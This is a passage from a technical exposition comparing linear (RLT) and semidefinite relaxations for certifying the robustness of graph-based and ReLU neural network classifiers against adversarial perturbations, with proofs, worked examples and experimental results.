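Bojchevski and Günnemann also give an alternative that needs no policy iteration, provided every node has at least one fixed edge. It assumes the highest conceivable PageRank score, πᵥ = 1, and turns every fragile edge at v off. This gives

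x̄ᵥ = dᵥ/(number of fixed edges at v).

The formula is quick to evaluate but can be extremely loose, because the walker is rarely at most nodes of a large graph. For a node with one fixed edge and nine fragile ones, x̄ᵥ is 10. If the walker is there for 0.1% of its steps, deleting one edge uses about 0.00011 units of the budget. One unit would allow roughly 9,000 such deletions, so the global budget would hardly restrict the adversary.

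In Anstreicher's experiments, narrower ranges improved RLT on a simple problem, placing n points in a unit square so that the smallest squared distance between any two is as large as possible. Plain RLT returned 2, the squared length of the diagonal, which is the worst possible bound. By symmetry, one can assume at least half the points lie in the right half of the square and at least half of those lie in the upper half. Narrowing the ranges this way lowered the RLT bound to 1/2 for every n from 5 to 50.

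### Experiments on citation graphs

Bojchevski and Günnemann tested the global budget on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They kept only the largest connected component of each graph, which left 2,810 nodes and 10,138 edges in Cora-ML. This exceeds the raw edge count, probably because it includes each link in both directions. They set α = 0.85 and let the adversary delete edges but not add them. They used the same fixed spanning tree and local budget formula as in their other experiments.

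These tests used 150 randomly chosen nodes instead of the whole test set. A global budget requires a separate linear program for each target node and rival class, which comes to 900 programs for 150 nodes of Cora-ML. With local budgets alone, 49 runs of policy iteration cover the entire graph.

The Cora-ML experiments used attack strengths of s = 6, 10 and 12. At s = 12, a node's local budget exceeds its number of edges, so only the global budget and the fixed tree restrict the adversary. The experiments compared the share of nodes certified under local budgets alone with the share certified when a global budget of up to about 200 deletions was added. Adding the global budget increased the number of certified nodes, and the paper concludes that it can significantly restrict the adversary.

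The dashed lines also mark where the semidefinite relaxation would lie, since its bound is the local-budget answer for every B. The distance from a dashed line up to the corresponding curve is the gain from replacing the semidefinite relaxation with RLT. On Citeseer, this gain was larger at s = 10 than at s = 6. That is plausible because a global budget can rule out more perturbations when the local budgets are large, even though large local budgets also make the global budget's penalty per flip less accurate.

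For Citeseer they also measured the share of nodes that were both certified and correctly classified. This share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under attack, because the worst attack may differ from node to node and a single attack may not succeed against all of them. It stayed fairly close to the clean accuracy at small global budgets and declined gradually as the budget grew.

The paper measured running time on random graphs in which every edge was fragile. The time to compute the RLT certificate grew linearly with the number of edges, in a plot with axes extending to about 200,000 edges and 50 seconds. To save time, the paper suggests sharing the preprocessing among all target nodes and stopping as soon as the margin against any rival class turns negative.

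These experiments show that the relaxed budget has an effect, but not how close the bounds are to the true worst cases. Bojchevski and Günnemann did not compare the bounds with exact answers on small sets of fragile edges, or with the strongest attacks they could find within the global budget. Either comparison would have shown how many of the uncertified nodes were actually fragile.

### Limits of the method

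A negative RLT bound is inconclusive, because some flips may count as less than one change against the budget, which lets the relaxed adversary make more than B changes. As with the semidefinite bound, the analyst can test the graph that the solution describes, which is usually easy to identify. Bojchevski and Günnemann point out that the relaxed problem is a Markov decision process with one extra constraint, and that some optimal policy for such a process mixes actions in at most one state, so the solution describes an ordinary graph everywhere else.

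Further RLT constraints could tighten the bound. According to Anstreicher, the standard method multiplies all pairs of linear inequalities, while Bojchevski and Günnemann multiply only the upper and lower limits on single variables. Multiplying the budget constraint (4f) by the limits on traffic would connect changes at different nodes, but it would also add products of counters and traffic from all over the graph to the program, which would then lose the compact form of (5).

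The certificate applies only to models whose margin is linear in PageRank because of the traffic equations (4b) to (4d). RLT can relax any product of variables with known bounds, so it can also be used on problems from graph convolutional networks.

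## Repairing the semidefinite relaxation by bounding the squares

The relaxed adversary exceeds the global budget by inflating the squares, so the natural repair is to cap them. Anstreicher proposed this in 2007, in the same passage that warns of infinite bounds. Any finite cap on the diagonal makes those bounds finite, but whether it also enforces a budget depends on which squares it covers and how tight it is.

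### Two kinds of cap

If yᵢ lies between 0 and u, its square is at most u², which gives the crude cap Yᵢᵢ ≤ u². A better cap comes from multiplying the variable's own two limits. Since yᵢ ≥ 0 and u − yᵢ ≥ 0, the product yᵢ(u − yᵢ) can't be negative, and replacing yᵢ² by Yᵢᵢ gives

Yᵢᵢ ≤ u·yᵢ.

This is the RLT inequality for a variable multiplied by itself. For a damage between 0 and 0.3, both caps equal the true square of 0.09 when the damage is 0.3. At 0.15, the true square is 0.0225, while the crude cap is still 0.09 and the better cap is 0.045. The semidefinite constraint adds the lower limit Yᵢᵢ ≥ yᵢ². Together with the better cap, it gives the smallest convex set that contains every possible pair (yᵢ, yᵢ²).

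For a binary variable yᵢ, the relaxation can impose Yᵢᵢ = yᵢ, as in the portfolio problem. The repair needs only the upper bound Yᵢᵢ ≤ yᵢ, because the adversary gains by increasing Yᵢᵢ, which stands in for the square yᵢ².

Caps also fix the dual, where the zeros on the diagonal of S̄ had ruled out any useful proof. A cap with weight α adds α(yᵢ² − u·yᵢ) to the weighted sum, so the diagonal entry can be α instead of 0. *On Convex Relaxations for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Anstreicher, 2010) connects this to an older method called αBB, which adds such terms to a nonconvex function until it becomes convex. For variables between 0 and 1, it proves that the capped semidefinite relaxation is never weaker than αBB, whatever weights αBB uses. For problems whose constraints involve only squares, *Semidefinite relaxation and nonconvex quadratic optimization* (1998) proves that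 the relaxation has a relative accuracy of π/2 − 1, or about 0.57.

### Capping one variable of a pair

Take a single condition xβ = 0, with x between 0 and u and β between 0 and 1. If only the entry for β² is capped, the relaxation has the same weakness as the five-edge relaxation with binary switches. Setting the entry for xβ to 0 requires only that the entry for x² be at least x²/(1 − β), and the adversary can raise that entry without limit. So for any β strictly between 0 and 1, the relaxation still allows the entry for xβ to be 0 when x is positive.

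In the graph program, therefore, caps on the counters alone achieve almost nothing. Deleting an existing edge should require β⁰ᵢⱼ = 1, but the adversary can set β⁰ᵢⱼ to a tiny positive number and inflate the square of the traffic. In the Citeseer experiment, the local budgets allow 5,226 changes in total, and a global budget of one could cover all of them at about 0.00019 units each. The bound is correct at B = 0 but equals the local-budget answer at every positive B.

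Capping only x fails in a different way. The condition becomes

(entry for β²) ≥ β²/(1 − x/u),

so any x below u passes. In the five-edge example, the second factor is the complement of a switch, 1 − βᵢ. The adversary can do 0.299 damage through every edge with all the switches at zero, as long as it declares a square of at least 300 for each complement. The total damage can come as close to 1.5 as it likes, so this version gives the wrong answer even for a budget of zero.

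### Capping both variables

With both caps in place, the adversary's best choice is to raise both squares to their limits, since larger diagonal entries can only help a matrix to be positive semidefinite. The relaxation then permits the pair (x, β) with a declared product of 0 exactly when the matrix M with these rows is positive semidefinite:

- (1, x, β)
- (x, ux, 0)
- (β, 0, β)

**Claim.** For 0 ≤ x ≤ u and 0 ≤ β ≤ 1, M ⪰ 0 exactly when x/u + β ≤ 1.

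*Proof.* For any vector z = (a, b, c),

zᵀMz = ux(b + a/u)² + β(c + a)² + (1 − x/u − β)a².

The first two terms are never negative. If x/u + β ≤ 1, the third isn't either, so M is positive semidefinite. Conversely, the vector (1, −1/u, −1) makes the first two terms vanish and leaves 1 − x/u − β, which must be at least 0 if M is positive semidefinite. ∎

Multiplying by u turns the condition into x + uβ ≤ u, the inequality that RLT gives for a zero product. The same vector also yields a direct proof that every real attack obeys it. Start from (1 − x/u − β)² ≥ 0 and expand:

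1 − 2x/u − 2β + x²/u² + β² + 2xβ/u ≥ 0.

The product xβ is 0, x² is at most ux, and β² is at most β. Substituting these gives 1 − x/u − β ≥ 0. The upper bounds on x² and β² eliminate the squared terms, which the relaxation cannot do without them.

The crude caps, u² and 1, are weaker. The corresponding matrix is positive semidefinite when (x/u)² + β² ≤ 1, so the permitted points fill a quarter of an ellipse instead of a triangle. With a budget of two in the five-edge example, the adversary can set every switch to 0.4. Each complement is then 0.6, which allows 80% of the full damage at every edge, or 1.2 in total. The effect of each choice on the margin is as follows:

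| Limits on the squares | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Better caps on the damages only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Better caps on the switches only | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crude caps on damages and complements | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Better caps on both | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| True worst-case margin | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

### The whole graph program

The calculation for one pair applies to the whole 2019 program because the program's pairs share no variables. At each fragile edge, x⁰ᵢⱼ occurs only in a product with β¹ᵢⱼ, and x¹ᵢⱼ only in a product with β⁰ᵢⱼ. The caps on the traffic use the same upper bound as RLT, x̄ᵢ/dᵢ, so choosing x̄ᵢ requires the same care.

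The remaining question is whether the large matrix restricts the adversary more than its 3×3 blocks do. The program leaves unspecified every entry of Y that links two different pairs. *Positive Definite Completions of Partial Hermitian Matrices* (Grone, Johnson and colleagues, 1984) studies when such gaps can be filled, using a graph with a node for each row of the matrix and a line for each specified off-diagonal entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has a line joining two nodes that are not neighbours on the cycle. If the diagonal is specified and the graph is chordal, a positive semidefinite completion exists whenever every fully specified block is positive semidefinite.

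For the graph program, the row that starts with 1 has a line to every other row, and each pair adds one line, which gives a set of triangles that meet at a single node. Every cycle stays within one triangle, so the graph is chordal, and the fully specified blocks are the 3×3 matrices above. One can also write the completion explicitly by setting each missing entry to the product of its two variables. Then Y − yyᵀ has nonzero entries only inside the 2×2 blocks for the pairs, so it is positive semidefinite when all of those blocks are.

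The capped semidefinite relaxation therefore imposes exactly the RLT inequalities, and for every B

capped semidefinite bound = RLT bound.

This equivalence follows from the equations of Bojchevski and Günnemann, who discuss neither caps nor a repaired semidefinite relaxation. They therefore lost no accuracy by using RLT instead of this repair. With 1,000 fragile edges, a semidefinite solver would have to handle a matrix with 4,001 rows, or 2,000 separate 3×3 matrices, to reproduce the effect of the single linear constraint (5).

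Gu, Dey and Richard (2022) prove a closely related result in *Solving sparse separable bilinear programs using lifted bilinear cover inequalities*. For problems with variables between 0 and 1 in which each variable occurs in only one product, they show that adding the semidefinite constraint to the McCormick inequalities leaves the bound unchanged, even with general linear terms in the constraints. The proof starts from a solution of the linear relaxation, sets each square equal to its variable, and gives the products that don't appear in the problem their true values. The error in each product that does appear is then at most the excess in either square, so the 2×2 test holds. The theorem covers the graph program once the traffic is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the semidefinite constraint adds nothing to RLT there. The 3×3 calculation also shows that the capped semidefinite relaxation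 matches RLT without including the RLT inequalities.

The uncapped relaxation's failure also follows from the 1984 paper by Grone and colleagues. They note that rows with unspecified diagonal entries never prevent a completion, because large enough values for those entries always work. In the uncapped relaxation, every diagonal entry except the 1 in the corner is unspecified.

### Constraints that could change the result

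The equivalence holds for the program as written, with only the caps added. A natural extra constraint is the square of the equation β⁰ᵢⱼ + β¹ᵢⱼ = 1. Without the caps, this constraint does not repair the relaxation, because the adversary can still inflate both counters' squares by lowering their declared product to compensate. If all the variables are capped, adding it has no effect, because RLT already describes the smallest convex set for a single edge when the only known limits on the edge's traffic are 0 and x̄ᵢ/dᵢ.

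A positive lower limit on the traffic would help. Suppose x̄ᵢ/dᵢ is the most traffic that can reach a fragile edge and ℓ is the least. By (4c), x⁰ᵢⱼ + x¹ᵢⱼ ≥ ℓ. Multiplying by β⁰ᵢⱼ gives

x⁰ᵢⱼβ⁰ᵢⱼ + x¹ᵢⱼβ⁰ᵢⱼ ≥ ℓβ⁰ᵢⱼ.

The second product is 0 by (4e). The first equals x⁰ᵢⱼ, because β⁰ᵢⱼ = 1 − β¹ᵢⱼ and x⁰ᵢⱼβ¹ᵢⱼ = 0. This leaves the linear inequality x⁰ᵢⱼ ≥ ℓβ⁰ᵢⱼ.

In the original three-node example, the traffic xₜ is 2/3 with the extra edge and 4/3 without it, so ℓ = 1/3. Adding the edge makes x⁰ₜₛ zero. The new inequality then forces β⁰ₜₛ = 0 and β¹ₜₛ = 1, so the addition uses a full unit of the budget instead of the half unit it uses under (5). The relaxed adversary could still save some budget at other nodes by splitting traffic between "on" and "off". Policy iteration can supply a lower limit, because xᵥ is never below the node's PageRank score and the algorithm can find the lowest score.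 Bojchevski and Günnemann used zero as the lower limit throughout.

Multiplying constraints from different parts of the graph could tighten both relaxations further, but it would make the program much larger. The full version of RLT described in *Relaxations of KKT Conditions do not Strengthen Finite RLT and SDP-RLT Bounds* (Yıldırım, 2025) would create about 141 million products from the Citeseer program's 16,782 variables, even before the counters are included.

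Such products would link the pairs into cycles, and the semidefinite constraint may then exclude points that RLT allows. Grone and colleagues give an example with a cycle of four. Each diagonal entry is 1, three of the four neighbouring pairs have the entry 1, and the last pair has −1. Every specified 2×2 block is positive semidefinite. But in any positive semidefinite completion, the three entries of 1 would force the first and last rows to be identical, which contradicts the −1, so no such completion exists. A linear relaxation that constrains pairs one at a time can miss such a contradiction.

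### Where the semidefinite constraint gains

Three coins are a simpler example of the same effect. If each coin lands heads half the time, two of them can always land on opposite sides and never show heads together, but a third coin can't then be the opposite of both. Binary variables with a relaxed value of 1/2 behave like these coins because a relaxed solution stands for a mixture of 0/1 choices.

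Suppose all three pairs have the same product p. RLT checks each pair separately and allows p = 0. The capped semidefinite relaxation also uses the square of the sum,

(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − 3/2)² ≥ 0.

With each square at most 1/2, this becomes 6p − 3/4 ≥ 0, so p is at least 1/8. The true minimum is 1/6. To average 3/2 heads with as few pairs of heads as possible, half of the throws must show exactly one head and the other half exactly two. Half of the throws then contain one pair of heads, divided equally among the three possible pairs, so each pair occurs in 1/6 of all throws.

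The triangle inequality y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ Y₁₂ + Y₁₃ + Y₂₃ + 1, which holds for all 0/1 values, also gives 1/6. With more variables the comparison changes:

| Variables of mean 1/2 | RLT | RLT with triangle inequalities | Capped semidefinite | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.200 |
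| 10 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The capped semidefinite relaxation is exact for every even number of variables here, while RLT stays at zero.

This difference can decide whether a prediction is certified. Suppose a prediction has a clean margin of 0.4 and the adversary can flip any subset of three edges. Each flip lowers the margin by 0.3, but each pair of flips overlaps, which raises it by 0.3. One or two flips therefore lower the margin by 0.3 in total, and three leave it unchanged, so the true worst-case margin is 0.1. RLT sets each flip to 1/2 and each overlap to 0, which lowers the margin by 0.45 and gives a bound of −0.05, too low to certify the prediction. The capped semidefinite relaxation lowers the margin by at most 0.3375, and its bound of 0.0625 certifies the prediction.

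The semidefinite constraint can also gain on complementarity constraints if they share variables. In the pipeline problem of Kimizuka and colleagues, at most one pipeline at a node may run, so the product of any two flows there is zero. Let flow xᵢ have the upper limit uᵢ, and cap every square. Expanding (1 − Σxᵢ/uᵢ)² ≥ 0 as before gives

Σxᵢ/uᵢ ≤ 1.

With five pipelines, this permits the equivalent of one running at full capacity, which is the true limit. RLT only requires xᵢ/uᵢ + xⱼ/uⱼ ≤ 1 for each pair, so all five can run at half capacity.

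Goemans and Tuncel, in *When Does the Positive Semidefiniteness Constraint Help In Lifting Procedures*, describe a similar contrast for 0/1 problems. They study two procedures by Lovász and Schrijver that tighten a linear relaxation in rounds, only one of which has a semidefinite constraint. Both set each square equal to its variable. If a problem forbids choosing any two of p objects together, the semidefinite procedure derives the rule "at most one of the p" in a single round, whereas the linear one needs p − 2 rounds. But the semidefinite constraint doesn't help in the worst case, because they construct a problem on which both procedures need as many rounds as there are variables.

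### Where RLT is tighter

For a single product, RLT gives the exact range and the capped semidefinite relaxation may not. For example, if two variables between 0 and 1 have values 0.2 and 0.5, RLT allows a product from 0 to 0.2. The caps let the relaxed squares exceed the squares of these values by up to 0.16 and 0.25. The geometric mean of these excesses is 0.2, so the semidefinite constraint allows the product to be up to 0.2 away from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Two variables between 0 and 1 cannot have a negative product or one larger than the smaller factor.

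This weakness is harmless in the graph program, which fixes every product at 0, because both relaxations allow that value under the same condition. It matters when the adversary can choose the product. In the version of the five-edge problem that maximizes 0.3 × (a₁β₁ + … + a₅β₅), RLT is exact, while the semidefinite bound is finite with caps but still loose. The largest product the capped semidefinite relaxation allows for a given βᵢ is (βᵢ + √βᵢ)/2. Dividing a budget of two equally among the edges gives an upper bound of about 0.774 on the objective, and the resulting margin of 0.226 still certifies the prediction. At a budget of three, the lower bound on the margin falls to about −0.03, although the true margin is 0.1.

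Combining RLT with the semidefinite constraint gives a tighter relaxation than either alone. For two variables between 0 and 1, Anstreicher computed the volume of the region that RLT allows for the variables, their squares and their product. Adding the semidefinite constraint removes exactly 75% of that volume, and no convex relaxation can remove more. The constraint rules out invalid combinations of squares and products, so it doesn't help with a problem that has one product and no squares. For three variables, Khajavirad notes that even the semidefinite, McCormick and triangle conditions together are not exact, and that no explicit description of the exact set in the original variables is known.

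Khajavirad's own relaxations combine the two techniques more closely. They multiply a whole semidefinite matrix by a nonnegative factor, such as yₖ or 1 − yₖ, and then replace each product with a new variable. For minimization over a box, the result is exact if the variables with positive squared terms form connected groups of at most two, where two variables are connected if their product appears in the objective. The number of constraints can grow exponentially but stays manageable for some sparse problems.

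### Comparisons on test problems

Anstreicher's 2007 experiments measured these differences on 15 problems that maximize a quadratic function of 30 variables between 0 and 1. The objectives mix upward and downward curvature, so the uncapped semidefinite bound would be infinite on all of them. With 30 variables there can be as many as 435 products of different variables, and a variable can occur in 29 of them. The gap is the amount by which a bound exceeds the true maximum, as a percentage of that maximum:

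| Relaxation | Average gap | Largest gap | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 76.94% | 139.91% | about 1 second |
| Capped semidefinite | 5.58% | 14.13% | about 1 second |
| Both together | 0.41% | 3.06% | over 200 seconds |

For problems of this kind, the capped semidefinite relaxation is the better choice for the same computing time. Anstreicher's 2010 paper extended the tests to 54 problems with 20 to 60 variables. The capped semidefinite relaxation had an average gap of 5.969%, and adding RLT constraints reduced it to 0.499%. The combination solved 29 problems exactly, and adding triangle inequalities closed the gap on 24 of the other 25. On the last problem, the gap fell from 18.304% to 8.664% with RLT and to 0.144% with triangle inequalities. *Extended Triangle Inequalities for Nonconvex Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2025) reports problems with only 5 to 10 variables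 on which this combination is not exact, and introduces further inequalities that almost always improve the bound on them.

Bao, Sahinidis and Tawarmalani (2011), in *Semidefinite relaxations for quadratically constrained quadratic programming*, compared eight semidefinite relaxations on 700 random problems with up to 60 variables. The two tightest were equivalent, and one of them adds part of RLT to the standard semidefinite relaxation. The gaps of these two averaged 3%, against up to 19% for weaker relaxations, but they took about a thousand times as long to solve. A faster semidefinite relaxation, built by adding redundant nonlinear constraints before taking the Lagrangian dual, had an average gap of 13% and took a few seconds to solve.

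Additional products of constraints can sometimes make RLT as strong as the semidefinite relaxation with less computation. In the problem of placing points in a unit square, plain RLT gives a bound of 2, while the capped semidefinite relaxation gives about 1.02 for 50 points. Numbering the points in order of horizontal position excludes no arrangement. When Anstreicher multiplied these order constraints by the limits on the variables, the RLT bound fell to the semidefinite value for every number of points tested, up to 50. With narrower ranges for the variables as well, the two bounds again agreed for 50 points, and the RLT bound took 36 seconds to compute, compared with 54 for the semidefinite bound.

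These averages do not predict the result on the graph program, where the capped semidefinite relaxation and RLT agree exactly. The test problems have dense networks of products, while each variable in the graph program occurs in only one product. Even within the box-constrained class, the result varies by instance. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (Qiu and Yıldırım, 2023) gives complete algebraic descriptions of the instances on which RLT is exact and of those on which the SDP-RLT combination is exact.

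### Complementarity constraints that add no information

Complementarity constraints also arise from optimality conditions. At a minimum over linear constraints, each inequality either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero, so the product of its slack and its multiplier is zero. Adding these conditions to a quadratic program with a finite minimum leaves that minimum unchanged. Yıldırım proves that if the feasible region is nonempty and bounded, adding them improves neither the RLT bound nor the combined bound.

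The paper gives an example with an unbounded region but a finite RLT bound, which is enough for the linear half of the result to apply. The problem is to minimize ½(x₁ + x₂)² subject to −2 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The true minimum is 0, but RLT gives −2 because it allows the entry for (x₁ + x₂)² to be −4. RLT can therefore set squares too low, which is the opposite of the error in the uncapped semidefinite relaxation. Adding the optimality conditions leaves the bound at −2, while the semidefinite constraint forbids a negative square and gives the true minimum.

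Yıldırım's theorem concerns optimality conditions, which follow from the problem they are added to. It does not make the product conditions (4e) in the graph program redundant, because deleting them changes the true answer.

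## Neural network certificates in which the semidefinite relaxation is tighter

Even the capped semidefinite relaxation does no better than RLT on the graph program. The results are different for image classifiers, which are the source of much of semidefinite relaxations' reputation for accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues designed their relaxation for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The adversary may change each pixel's value by up to ε.

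### Squares in a ReLU network

Let z be a unit's output and s = Wx its weighted sum. Then z = max(s, 0) exactly when

- z ≥ 0,
- z ≥ s,
- z(z − s) = 0.

The product condition requires z to equal 0 or s, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. This is a complementarity constraint, like (4e) in the graph program, but here the two factors share the variable z, so the expanded product, z² = zs, contains a square.

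Raghunathan and colleagues also write the range of each input as a quadratic constraint. If x lies between l and u, then (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, and therefore

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

This is a diagonal cap, and with l = 0 it reduces to the cap Yᵢᵢ ≤ u·yᵢ.

The cap on the inputs also limits the squares of the outputs. Take a unit with a single input and weight 1, so that s = x, and let X, Z and Y be the matrix entries for x², z² and xz. The relaxed ReLU condition is Z = Y, and the semidefinite constraint requires Y² ≤ XZ. Substituting Z for Y gives Z ≤ X, so the cap, which limits X, also limits Z.

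A similar step limits the output itself. For a real ReLU, 2z − x equals |x|. In the relaxation, the entry for (2z − x)² is 4Z − 4Y + X, which equals X because Z = Y. An entry for a square is never less than the true square, so

|2z − x| ≤ √X, and hence z ≤ (x + √X)/2.

If x lies between −1 and 1, the cap gives X ≤ 1 and z is at most (x + 1)/2. Without the cap, X could grow without limit, and so could z. Leaving the squares uncapped only disabled the budget in the graph program, but here it would usually make the bound infinite.

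In a deeper network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the limits carry over. Capping only the pixels therefore keeps the bound finite, but very loose. Raghunathan and colleagues tighten it by computing a range for every hidden unit and capping its square too. Without the hidden caps, the certified error rate was above 90%. They call such certificates "vacuous", but the constraints still have an effect, unlike the product conditions in the graph program.

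### Units that share inputs

The usual linear relaxation of a ReLU keeps z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s and adds an upper limit, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. When the sum s is between −1 and 1, this line gives z ≤ (s + 1)/2, the same limit that the semidefinite relaxation gives. The semidefinite relaxation has an advantage when several units depend on the same inputs.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two units,

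z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and an adversary who wants to maximize z₁ + z₂. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1. The true maximum is 2, for example at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Each weighted sum can reach 2 or −2, so the linear relaxation allows z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding these gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, and the bound is 3.

Let A and B be the matrix entries for (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². The semidefinite relaxation requires

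z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (√A + √B)/2.

The linear bound corresponds to A = B = 4. But the cross terms cancel in A + B, leaving twice the sum of the entries for x₁² and x₂². The caps limit each entry to at most 1, so A + B ≤ 4. The adversary does best with A = B = 2, which gives a bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.41. As with the three coins, the matrix rules out a combination of values that look possible separately.

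The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear relaxation grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider m units with d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and choose every weight at random as 1 or −1. The adversary maximizes the sum of the outputs. At x = 0, every unit can output d/2 in the linear relaxation, so the linear bound is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

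The proof depends on the caps, which limit the total of the inputs' squares to d. Each output's square is at most the entry for the square of its weighted sum. Summed over all units, the outputs' squares therefore total at most ‖W‖²d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs sum to at most √m · ‖W‖ · √d. For random signs, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d with high probability.

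The semidefinite bound also has the right order of magnitude when m ≥ d, because an adversary who sets every input to 1 or −1 at random already gets a total of about 0.4m√d.

### Results on handwritten digits

Raghunathan and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Grad-NN and LP-NN each have one hidden layer of 500 units. Their designers had trained Grad-NN against a different semidefinite bound and LP-NN against the linear one. PGD-NN has three hidden layers, and its training used attacks instead of certificates. The attack column gives the error rate under a strong attack, which no valid certificate can beat:

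| Network | Error under attack | Not certified, semidefinite | Not certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| LP-NN | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD-NN | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The linear relaxation worked only on LP-NN, the network trained using its bound. The relaxation is exact for a hidden unit whose weighted sum keeps the same sign across the range of allowed perturbations. On a typical image, the perturbation could switch 20% of LP-NN's hidden units on or off, compared with 75% of Grad-NN's. The semidefinite relaxation was slightly better even on LP-NN, but it took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear one.

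Many of the images it failed to certify may really be fragile. The attack left an average margin of 1.2 on them, compared with 4.5 on the certified images.

### Dropping the linear inequalities

The constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s matter as well as the caps. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) defines a weaker version, SDP-cert-loose, that omits these two inequalities but keeps the caps and the condition z² = zs. The adversary can then pick z = 0 or z = s for each unit, whichever does more damage, so it can switch off a unit whose sum is positive or make a unit output a negative number. The bound remains finite because the limit |2z − x| ≤ √X uses neither inequality.

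On an image of an 8, the bound on a rival class's lead over the correct class averaged −0.54 across the nine rivals with all constraints and −0.27 without the two inequalities. Removing the inequalities raised the bound for the rival class 2 from −0.18 to 0.04. Certification requires a negative bound for every rival, so the weaker relaxation failed to certify the image, although the bounds for the other eight rivals were negative.

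Maleki and Adibi also restored the inequalities one at a time on Grad-NN, again at ε = 0.1. The weakest version certified 42% of images, and restoring z ≥ 0 raised this to 88%. Restoring z ≥ s as well certified no more images but raised the time from 152 to 329 minutes per image. (Their text also mentions omitting a quadratic constraint from the weaker versions, but the formula for SDP-cert-loose keeps both, and without either of them the bound would generally be infinite.)

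### When the linear relaxation is tighter

The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues is not always tighter than the linear one. They note that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU unit. The two are equally tight only when the unit's input range is symmetric around zero. For an input x between −1 and 3, the linear upper bound on the output z is z ≤ 0.75(x + 1), while the semidefinite bound is z ≤ (x + √(2x + 3))/2. At x = 0, these bounds are 0.75 and about 0.87.

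This difference can make certification fail. Suppose we add a second unit w = ReLU(x + 1), whose input is never negative, and a rival's lead is z − 0.75w − 0.1. The true maximum is −0.1, so the prediction is robust. The linear relaxation also gives −0.1, because it enforces w = x + 1. The semidefinite relaxation allows x = 0.5, z = 1.25 and w = 1.5, with an entry of 4 for x². The relaxed lead is then 0.025, so the semidefinite relaxation can't certify the prediction.

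Adding the linear relaxation's inequalities to the semidefinite program solves this problem. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues prove in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) that a semidefinite bound is at least as tight as the linear one if it keeps all the linear constraints and uses the same variable ranges. They caution that this result does not apply to arbitrary implementations. Batten and colleagues had already tightened the semidefinite relaxation with linear cuts in 2021.

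### Testing only a few pairs

In the same paper, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues propose a relaxation between the linear and semidefinite ones. It keeps the linear constraints and adds variables for at most 32 products per hidden layer, chosen using a score that estimates their effect on the result. Each product must satisfy the McCormick inequalities and the 2×2 test, which makes the problem a second-order cone program.

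The 2×2 tests had no effect in the pipeline problem of Kimizuka and colleagues because the squares had no upper limits. In these neural network certificates, the input squares do have upper limits, and the equation z² = zs ties each hidden unit's square to products with known limits.

The results on Grad-NN at ε = 0.1 were:

| Relaxation | Images certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | not reported |
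| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |

An attack showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust. The second-order cone relaxation closed more than half of the gap between the other two relaxations and took about a thousandth of the semidefinite program's time. On small convolutional networks, it raised the share of images certified as robust from 0% to 86.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.010, and from 2.00% to 41.02% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ε = 0.001.

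The exact percentages on Grad-NN deserve some caution because they are consistent with a sample of only 65 images, of which the three methods would have certified 8, 34 and 56. For a network of the same name and the same ε, the linear result also ranges from 3% in 2018 to 42% in Maleki and Adibi's tests. Different samples of images are unlikely to explain this range, so the implementations probably differ. The semidefinite relaxation was far ahead in all three papers, certifying 80% to 88% of images.

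The comparison with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, is much closer. On networks trained for certification, the shares of images certified by the second-order cone verifier and α,β-CROWN were within three percentage points of each other wherever both finished. On MNIST, the second-order cone verifier took an average of 43 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN took 40. At one larger perturbation, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two networks, while the second-order cone verifier finished but certified only 7% to 8% of images.

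### A budget on the sum of squares

An ℓ₂ perturbation may change every pixel, but the squares of the changes must add up to at most ρ². Like the global budget on edges, this limit applies to all the changes together, but it suits the semidefinite relaxation because it limits squares directly.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, exploit this by splitting each number x into a positive part u and a negative part v, so that x = u − v. At least one part must be zero, which gives the complementarity constraint uv = 0. For each number, the relaxation requires the matrix with these rows to be positive semidefinite:

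- (1, u, v)
- (u, U, 0)
- (v, 0, V)

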